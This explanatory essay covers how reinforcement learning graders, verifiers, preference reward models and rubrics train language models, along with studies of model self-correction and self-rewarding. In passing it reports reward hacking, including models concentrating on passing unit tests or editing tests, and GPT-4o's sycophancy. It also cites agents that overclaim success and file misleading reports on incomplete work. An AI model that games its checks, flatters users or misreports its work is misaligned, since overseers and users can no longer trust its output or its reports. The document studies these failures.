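# Why training models on tasks without clean ground truth relies on human-written rubrics and verifiers

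## How reinforcement learning depends on a grader

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. It underlies the programs that mastered chess and Go. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, get most of their knowledge from an earlier stage called pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The reinforcement learning that follows has driven much of their recent improvement in mathematics and programming. Unlike pre-training, it requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

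The rules of chess determine who won, but no such rules determine whether a market report, a lesson plan or a letter explaining a diagnosis is good. Somebody has to decide what a good one looks like before training can begin, so AI companies hire doctors, scientists and other specialists to write rubrics for grading a model's output.

The model being trained is called the *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, which may be a single paragraph or several hours of typing commands and clicking buttons. The *grader*, which can be a program, a person or another model, gives each rollout a number called the *reward*. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a training task as a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that determines how far the policy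 met it. The policy attempts the task in an *environment*, which is the set of files, tools or simulated applications it can act on.

### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual algorithm until then, proximal policy optimisation, needed a second network, about the same size as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Each attempt's reward was compared with that prediction to determine whether the attempt had gone better or worse than usual. GRPO replaces the second network's prediction with an average: the policy attempts the same question many times (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), and each attempt is compared with the group's average score.

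The grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm converts each score into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the scores spread around their average. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, the known answer is 408, and the policy makes four attempts. If two are correct and receive a reward of 1, and two are wrong and receive 0, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

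| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward − average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of attempts 1 and 4 more probable and the text of attempts 2 and 3 less probable. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that wrote the attempt, then multiplies that ratio by the advantage. Training increases the total of these products. To keep the step small, the algorithm stops giving credit once the ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1, and it subtracts a penalty as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

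If all four attempts had ended in 408, the average would be 1, so every difference from it, and therefore every advantage, would be 0. (The standard deviation would also be 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Four failures would also make every advantage 0. In either case, only the penalty for drift could change the model, however much computing power went into producing the attempts. Barber and Denain found that buyers of training tasks therefore look for questions that the policy solves only some of the time, with at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

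One success can be enough because the method divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt out of 64 succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, because advantages grow when the spread of scores is small. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a simpler version, in which the advantage is just the reward minus the average. The attempts in the table would then get +0.5 and −0.5.

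Neither formula contains anything about arithmetic, so the training step depends on the quality of an attempt only through the reward column. If attempt 1 was a clear derivation and attempt 4 was confused but reached 408 by luck, both still get an advantage of +1. In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same credit, including tokens in mistaken reasoning. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which assigns credit more precisely but requires a grader that can judge individual steps. If the grader had wrongly accepted 398, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0, 1, and the wrong answer would have received an advantage of about +0.58, the same as the correct answers.

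### When a program can do the grading

The multiplication had a *ground truth*, a known correct answer or outcome for checking an attempt. A *verifier* is a grader that uses a program to check a definite condition, such as whether an answer matches the ground truth. Researchers call training on a verifier's rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reward rule is short. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the response is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise.

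Such a grader is attractive because it is cheap and fast, and it grades the same answer the same way however many rollouts it has scored. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, began the current wave of this training, using mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, note that o1's largest gains came in those same fields. DeepSeek's first demonstration of GRPO used ground truth slightly less directly, through a learned reward model trained on labels that a rule had assigned according to whether answers were correct.

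How much of a task a program can check varies a good deal, and five examples mark out the range.

Graders vary in how much they rely on opinion, and a formal proof checker doesn't rely on it at all. The checker is a small program that accepts a proof, written in a language such as Lean, only if every step follows from the rules. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker also accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

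The next example is a bug fix with tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of such tasks, the policy receives a software project in which some tests fail. After the fix, the grader reruns those tests, along with others that passed before and should still pass. This is a strong check on whether the program behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover, but a weak check on everything else. If a function that calculates delivery dates has a bug, one programmer might correct the function, while another might leave it alone and paste a corrected copy of its forty lines into the one place where the bug had appeared. Both fixes pass every test and receive a reward of 1, but the second leaves the next maintainer with two versions of the same logic, one of which is wrong.

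A researcher at an AI company made the general point to Barber and Denain: many solutions pass the unit tests, and some of them make better engineering trade-offs than others. Patel and AJ go further and argue that heavy use of unit tests makes models concentrate on passing tests rather than on writing good code. The GRPO formula explains why it could happen. When two passing fixes earn the same reward, the algorithm has no reason to prefer the cleaner one, and if the messy kind is easier to produce, the policy will produce it more often and collect the reward more often. (Gaining reward without doing what the grader was meant to measure is known as reward hacking, and the extreme version is a model that edits the tests.)

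A grader can check some spreadsheet work, such as a pivot table of revenue by region, by comparing the output with a reference solution. A program can check only part of a five-year forecast for a new business. It can confirm that the totals add up and that cells contain live formulas instead of typed-in numbers. But comparing the forecast with stored figures can't establish whether 12% annual growth is a sensible assumption for this company, or whether a colleague could find and change that assumption, because another competent analyst would have built a different sheet.

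A program can check only the file and surface of a slide deck, such as whether it opens, whether it has ten slides, and whether any text runs off the edge. But a deck's value depends on whether the argument holds together, whether the chart supports its headline, and what the author chose to leave out. A program can check even less of a short story, little more than its word count and whether it is in English.

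So "verifiable" describes parts of tasks better than whole tasks. Every example except the proof has a part that can be checked and a part that can't, and the uncheckable part grows along the scale. If a company trains a model on the checkable part alone, the reward will rise, but how well the model does on the rest will depend largely on luck.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

The earlier solution was to learn the grader from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a single score that fits those choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

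P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by a point, the rater has about a 73% chance of preferring it. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model replaces the human raters and can score as many rollouts as the policy produces.

A person can often tell which of two stories is better without being able to say why. Preference training uses that judgement without asking for the reasons, a strength that any replacement has to match. But because raters give no reasons, the reward model learns whatever distinguished the winners from the losers, including things the raters would not have defended. Longer answers tend to look more thorough to a rater in a hurry, and headings, bullet points and a confident tone look professional. A policy can easily add these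 features, so training against the reward model can produce longer and better-formatted answers that are no more correct. A common remedy, which *DeepSeekMath* describes, is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. This limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

In a related case, OpenAI's GPT-4o became noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with its users and praising them. Patel and AJ attribute this in part to reinforcement learning on user preference data, in which people had rewarded responses that pleased them.

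A single score also gives little insight into why a model succeeded or failed, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A rise from 3.1 to 3.4 might reflect better reasoning or more bullet points. They describe a move since about 2023 towards *rubrics*, explicit lists of criteria that break a judgement of quality into parts, with a language model often acting as the judge. They say the success of verifiable rewards in mathematics and coding sped up this move by showing how little the same method could do for open-ended work.

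Companies now combine different kinds of grader. According to Patel and AJ, Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on more than 20 domains in one stage, using fixed rules where they applied, language-model judges with a reference answer where one existed, and judges without one for the rest. Patel and AJ argue that reinforcement learning can work even where no clear right answer exists. They point out that OpenAI had already used a judge with a rubric to train o1 and later models on when to refuse a request.

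### The gap in late 2026

If training depends on graders in this way, models should be strongest where grading is easiest. This is roughly true in late 2026, though there is less evidence for open-ended work because it is also hard to score in evaluations.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities in general to keep improving quickly. Part of their evidence comes from CRUX, a programme of long, realistic tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes its method. In each of two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent worked on the central question of a strong but unpublished research paper, and the people who wrote that paper graded the result. The agents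 completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers outright. The agents' recurring faults included poor judgement about what counts as publishable and failure to back out of dead ends.

The division between engineering and judgement is what one would expect from the argument about graders. But there were only two cases, and the graders may have graded more strictly because they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

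In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a broader set of results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is relevant here because scoring an argument is a grader's job. According to the same article, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had reported two days earlier that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

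Weak graders plausibly explain part of the gap, but this evidence doesn't isolate their effect. METR's original tasks were both easier and more verifiable than those of OpenAI's employees, and either difference could have affected the scores. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations and newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is fast progress on an open-ended task, though it is somewhat at odds with the verdict that none of the designs was useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

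### The argument in five premises

The case for human-written rubrics and verifiers rests on five claims. If the first three are true, the reward for most work has to come from something other than an answer key or the policy's evaluation of its own output. The fourth claim is that people can provide that reward, and the fifth is that for now they have to.

1. **Training improves only what the reward measures.** A quality that never changes the reward never changes the advantage. Read literally, "only" is too strong, because skills transfer. Patel and AJ give the example of OpenAI's o3, which can work out where someone took a photograph although nobody explicitly trained it to. Transfer has limits, however: the founder of one company that builds training tasks told Barber and Denain that mathematics carries over to other abilities less well than other kinds of task do. If practice on proofs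 and bug fixes also produced excellent slide decks, nobody would need a grader for slides.

2. **Most work has no programmable answer key.** This is a judgement about the ordinary run of professional tasks and not a count of them. The scale from proofs to stories suggests a weaker and safer version, that most work has a valuable part which no program can check.

3. **The model cannot reliably supply the reward from its own judgement.** If it could, the policy could mark its own rollouts and the supply of graders would be unlimited. The claim fails if models recognise good work much better than they produce it, and if that advantage survives once training begins to push against it.

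4. **Criteria written by people who know the work can supply it.** Two things have to be true here. Experts must be able to put into words enough of what they look for, which preference training never asked of them, and a judge must then apply those words faithfully to work that the experts have never seen.

5. **Models cannot yet write such criteria equally well without human input.** A language model can produce a plausible rubric for almost any task in seconds. The claim is that such a rubric is a worse guide for training than one that a knowledgeable person wrote or corrected, and of the five it is the most exposed to progress in the models themselves.

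## Can a model find the errors in its own work?

The case for human-written rubrics assumes that models cannot reliably judge their own work. Researchers have studied for years how well models check their work when asked to, outside of training, and call this *self-correction*. Their results look contradictory, partly because the term covers four different abilities.

### Four abilities

Suppose a model writes a memo advising a food wholesaler to open a second warehouse in the north. According to the memo, the warehouse will save £200,000 a year in delivery costs and cost £120,000 in rent, a gain of £80,000. The £200,000 is right only if all northern orders leave from the new building. But the model writes in a later paragraph that frozen goods, which account for half of that saving, must still come from the old one. The true saving is £100,000, so the warehouse would lose £20,000 a year.

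| Ability | Question to the model | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is this memo sound? | No |
| Localisation | Where does it go wrong? | The £200,000 saving includes frozen goods |
| Repair | Can you correct it? | A memo that shows a £20,000 loss and advises against the move |
| Comparison | Which of these two drafts is better? | The draft that leaves frozen goods out of the saving |

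A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It may say that the memo is unsound but blame the lack of a section on risks, which is detection without localisation. It may approve the memo, then redo the sums correctly once someone mentions the frozen goods. It may prefer the correct draft to the flawed one, perhaps because the correct draft has a neater breakdown by product, yet accept either draft when shown only one. If both drafts include the frozen goods, the model can pick the better one and still recommend a warehouse that loses money.

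Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found a similar separation between recognising errors and correcting them in a small study of older models on school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, but it corrected 43 of them when Li asked it to check and fix its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and corrected 45. Li suggests that some models solve the problem again and get it right without recognising the error. The two models made roughly half as many corrections when Li gave them their own guesses about where the error was. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

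Detecting errors and comparing outputs matter most for grading, because the training step uses only a numerical score. Repairing the errors helps the person who wants the memo, but it doesn't produce a score the algorithm can use.

### Detecting, explaining and choosing

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a short text, say whether a summary had flaws, and critique it. Each model learned all of these tasks together, so it should have been able to critique any flaw it could detect. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that the models were nonetheless better at telling whether their answers were flawed than at critiquing them, and that the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models.

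The critiques still helped human evaluators, who found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries with them than without. When a summary was deliberately misleading, the critiques raised the chance of spotting the intended flaw from 27% to 45%. The company later applied the idea to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), where contractors inserted subtle bugs into code for a critic to find. They rated separately whether a critique was comprehensive and whether it invented bugs, because the same critique can identify a serious bug and also report one that doesn't exist.

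Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can show a similar gap. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a problem that gave two conflicting amounts for the yarn someone had used. DeepSeek-R1 identified the conflict in its reasoning, settled on an interpretation, and gave an answer that didn't mention the conflict. A grader that read only the answer would have missed a flaw the model had found.

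*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick the best of their own answers, which ought to be easier than explaining what is wrong with them. Each model answered a question several times and then chose the answer it judged best. The paper compared the score of that choice with the score of an answer picked at random. The difference is one measure of the *generation-verification gap*, the amount by which a model's chosen answer beats its average answer. Across mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following, the models' choices were significantly better than random in only 2 of 56 tests.

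That result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the method favoured highly probable answers. These are often alike, so a model can gain little by choosing among them. In the paper's illustration, three of the four candidate answers are "Utah" in different words. The strongest models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, also did slightly better than random on nearly all the tasks. So the study is good evidence against assuming that models recognise good answers more easily than they produce them, but it doesn't show that they never do.

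### Errors in a model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by placing the same error in two positions. The statement that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, might appear in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 problems with genuine errors from language models. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as follows:

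blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the errors in users' messages, but after only 28% of the same errors in its own replies, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Because this figure compares two success rates, it doesn't mean that models leave 64.5% of their mistakes uncorrected in ordinary use.

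Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that models imitate after pre-training. People write and prefer polished answers, so the examples seldom include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in several training collections. The median example in ordinary instruction data contained none, while the medians in two large collections of text from reasoning models were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The test problems involved mathematics but more than 98% of the fine-tuning examples did not, which suggests that the model learned a habit of checking rather than new facts.

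Reinforcement learning can produce the same habit. When only the final answer earns reward, a rollout that makes an error and then corrects it scores as well as one with no errors, so training reinforces the correction too. Reasoning models are trained either with this kind of reinforcement learning or to imitate models that were. They showed a small or negative blind spot. A negative blind spot means that a model recovered more often from errors in its own replies than from errors in the user's message.

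The simplest remedy in the study was to add the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to that of the reasoning model R1. But every reply in the benchmark contained an error, so it could not show whether adding "Wait" also makes models change correct answers. The person adding "Wait" also knew there was an error to find, which a model doesn't know when checking its ordinary work.

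The effect was also much smaller for mistakes that models had made unprompted. When Tsui took errors that models had left in their own output and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch at least these errors but had not used it. They might have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case presenting those errors as someone else's would change little.

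This matters for the common advice to have a model review its work in a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this because the model then reads its work as outside text. That should help with errors that depend on position, but a fresh copy of the same model still has the same misconceptions. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found that most of the critics it tested, including some of the strongest, judged reasoning about audio recordings less accurately when they had written it themselves. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that self-critique cannot identify information that the model lacks. If the warehouse memo had left out frozen goods altogether, a model that didn't know about them could not have found the omission by rereading the memo.

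### What a second look repairs and breaks

A good check leaves correct work alone as well as catching faults. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to revise their answers without any new information and counted the changes in both directions:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those repaired) − (share right at first × share of those broken)

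Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. On a second pass, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones, it corrected 122 answers but made 159 wrong, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points.

The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had so few correct answers on school mathematics that it gained 25.5 points despite making 19.1% of them wrong. Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on the mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. In a separate comparison on the reading questions, instructions that pushed models harder to change their answers did more harm than good.

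Newer models show the same pattern on questions of judgement. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests models on decisions at turning points in research projects. After giving a first answer, the models could read more of the project's files and revise it, without being told whether it was correct. Across five models, the first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302. Terra's score rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.7% after the second. In one case, Opus switched to the correct plan on its first review, then abandoned it on its second because of a premise that the project's code contradicted. Some of the gains may have come from reading more files rather than from reconsidering the answer.

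*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Columbia University, helps explain why repeated checking goes wrong. Eight open models reasoned in separate steps. Each then judged whether its answer was right, looked for the first faulty step, and resumed from just before it. When the models judged their own work, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and passed 74.9% of right ones. With each further round, they flagged more of the correct answers still under review. The procedure still did more good than harm, correcting 10.8% of initially wrong answers and making 3.9% of initially right ones wrong.

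A restart from before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one that kept the error. Models found the right place to restart more often when their reasoning was divided into steps. Depending on the model, 36–90% of restarts were free of the error with this format, against 17–67% with continuous text. A consensus of three Claude models determined where each error lay, so these figures are better for comparing the two formats than for measuring absolute accuracy. When an outside check identified the wrong answers, the method achieved gains of 15–31%. Samanta and colleagues conclude that detecting errors remains the bottleneck when models work alone.

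### Finding a mistake in a long run

An agent's run can take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake may be far from the result it spoils. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. When an agent did notice, an error message had usually alerted it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

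The environment helped agents more in some kinds of work than in others. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task in 72%, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents doing other tasks in a computer terminal usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to poorer feedback, which left the agents aware of a problem but unable to confirm a fix. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty, so feedback might not explain the whole gap.

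Other models usually failed to identify the exact step where the mistake occurred. Of six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best identified it in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A judge that was one step off got no credit. Errors are harder to find in longer runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs. According to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model that reads a whole run of a research task may mistake harmless exploration for an error, focus on the final answer, or miss an early unsupported claim that later work depends on.

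Agents are also overconfident about their overall results. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents on physical tasks, all eight models estimated their performance more accurately after a run than before it, but they generally still overestimated how much they had completed. The robot-control agents in *CodeActionBench* (2026) claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of their failed attempts, depending on the configuration.

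An agent that falsely claims success may have noticed the fault. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file it had to review, and that agents' reports were often misleading about incomplete work. Current agents can easily check which files they have opened. One possible explanation in the paper is that training rewarded the appearance of completion. Whether an agent misses a fault or fails to report it, its verdict is equally unreliable as a grade.

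### Which gains need an outside signal

Current models catch many of their own errors, often without help. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of individual steps and 6.1 checks of the finished answer in each chain of reasoning. The checks of individual steps corrected faults before they could affect the answer. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that checks of the finished answer mostly end by restating it, whether or not it is right. A simple test of revision can therefore miss some of the benefit of longer reasoning, because much of the correction happens before the first answer appears.

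Models need no outside signal when they run these checks, but they often needed one to learn to run them. Tsui notes that reinforcement learning encourages models to make and correct errors while giving them ground-truth feedback on the result. Models can also learn to check their work through explicit training in verification. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports large improvements in small models trained this way.

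Some tasks state the conditions a correct answer must meet. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a list of conditions. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check against the list. When the models reviewed their answers, they corrected 65.66% of their errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on two harder reasoning benchmarks. Within one of those benchmarks, models improved more on the kinds of problem that were easier to verify.

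By contrast, in a word game with no single correct move, Haiku changed its clue about 99% of the time and scored lower. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing.

Mathematical proofs also contain most of the information a checker needs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at checking competition proofs, though less consistent, and that better prompts could close the gap. But *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) warns that a solution may pass a check of every step and still answer the wrong question, rest on a false premise or follow a poor plan. A step-by-step check of the warehouse memo would confirm that £200,000 minus £120,000 is £80,000, but it could miss faults of this kind.

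Models can also learn to find mistakes in long runs. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on runs with each step labeled correct or incorrect. Scout located the first mistake in a run better than much larger judges did, even in a scientific field it hadn't been trained on. When Scout chose among several runs by the same agent, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Scout judges runs without human help, but it learned from labels that people had checked.

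The clearest evidence on open-ended work comes from *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law essays, humanities questions and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and a response passes only if it satisfies every item. The researchers gave models up to five attempts and varied how much they told them between attempts.

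| Model | First attempt | Fifth, no help | Fifth, with the checklist | Fifth, with the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

Gemini could make most of the needed fixes once it had the criteria, but it gained less than two points by rereading its own work. When models saw only half of the criteria, they addressed those and still struggled with the rest. Law was a partial exception, as Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points there without help. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

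Failure to notice faults only partly explains the low scores. Nobody could guess every item an examiner had in mind, so a model might judge its essay sensibly and still miss some of them. Those omissions are understandable, but a grader without the examiner's standard would still pass the same incomplete essays. In *RefineBench*, the standard came from outside the models under test. Some universities and examining bodies had written their own checklists. For the other problems, language models drafted the items from reference answers, and the researchers then revised them by hand.

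## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgement

A model that often misjudges its own answers can still improve by training on those judgements, because the training step compares attempts with one another. The model's scores only have to favour the better attempts on average. Researchers have tried having a model score its own answers, rewarding the answer it gives most often, and rewarding the answers it is most confident in. All three methods have produced gains without an answer key, but in longer runs the gains have usually stopped or reversed.

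### How accurate a judge has to be

Suppose a judge flags some outputs as flawed. Flagged outputs earn 0 and the rest earn 1. If the judge flags flawed outputs at rate t and sound ones at rate f, flawed work earns 1 − t on average and sound work earns 1 − f. The difference is what training responds to:

lead of sound work = (1 − f) − (1 − t) = t − f

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

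| Flawed work flagged (t) | Sound work flagged (f) | Average reward, flawed | Average reward, sound | t − f | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 | The flaw becomes rarer |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Nothing, on average |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 | The flaw spreads |

A judge that misses four flaws in ten can therefore still train a policy well. If a judge flags flawed and sound work equally often, the policy learns nothing about that flaw, however many rollouts the judge scores. The judge in the last row harms the policy, which can happen when sound work looks worse than flawed work. For example, a warehouse memo that deals properly with frozen goods needs an exception, a second calculation and a disappointing conclusion, while a memo that ignores them is short and sounds confident.

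A single value of t also hides how much better the judge is at catching some flaws than others. Suppose half of the flawed memos contain arithmetic slips, which the judge flags 90% of the time, and the other half leave out the frozen goods, which it flags 5% of the time. It flags 10% of sound memos. Overall t is 0.475, well above f, and the memos improve at first as the arithmetic slips disappear. But memos that leave out the frozen goods score 0.95 on average, compared with 0.90 for sound ones, so training makes the omission more common, and quality can fall after its initial rise even though the judge has not changed.

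### Scoring its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers to open-ended requests. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a scale up to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

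The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama's win rate rose from 9.94% before it trained on its own scores to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. It also got better at ranking answers as people did. It did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

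The model first trained on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 sample evaluations that agreed with human rankings. People also gave it scoring instructions that awarded a point for each of five qualities, including relevance, coverage and clarity, so it was already judging by a short rubric.

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-scoring, and later work suggests that further rounds would have helped less. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found that performance dropped in the third round, both for its own method and for one that used the model as a judge, although reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed. *CREAM* (2024) attributes part of the problem to overconfidence, where the model treats small or unreliable differences between answers as real preferences. These errors accumulate from round to round, especially in models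 with around 7 billion parameters.

The chosen and rejected answers in each pair can also become too similar to teach the model anything. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quality gap between them shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds of training Llama 3.1 8B, because the worst answers improved along with the best. Taking rejected answers from the original model and chosen ones from a slightly more advanced version widened the gap again. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 29.44%, against 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same computing power. So some of the lost progress came from a lack of contrast between answers and not from bad judgement.

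*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a newer method that does not use the human examples. Qwen3-8B writes four answers and compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. The model also earns a reward as a judge when its verdict agrees with the overall ranking. After a few dozen training steps, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. When Ou and colleagues trained the same model with the 2024 self-rewarding method, but without the human examples, it scored 51.29%, slightly below its starting score.

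*SERL* is therefore good evidence that a model can improve at open-ended work by comparing its own answers. However, the training ran for only a few dozen steps, and a judge can be consistent but wrong. If the judge always picks the confident memo that omits the frozen goods, its verdicts will still match its ranking perfectly.

### Rewarding agreement

When questions have short answers, training can reward a model's most common answer instead of relying on its judgement. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched it. It trained models on the test questions themselves, but without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, while its score on a set of graduate-level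 science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The trained model outperformed its original majority vote. In one experiment with a smaller model, its average score after training was more than 20 points higher than the original vote's score. As the model improved, its votes also improved, which gave it better labels to learn from.

At the start of training on the AIME questions, the majority vote picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight attempts give 7, 7, 3, 4, 9, 15, 20 and 31. The vote picks 7, but the other six attempts are also wrong and correctly get a reward of 0.

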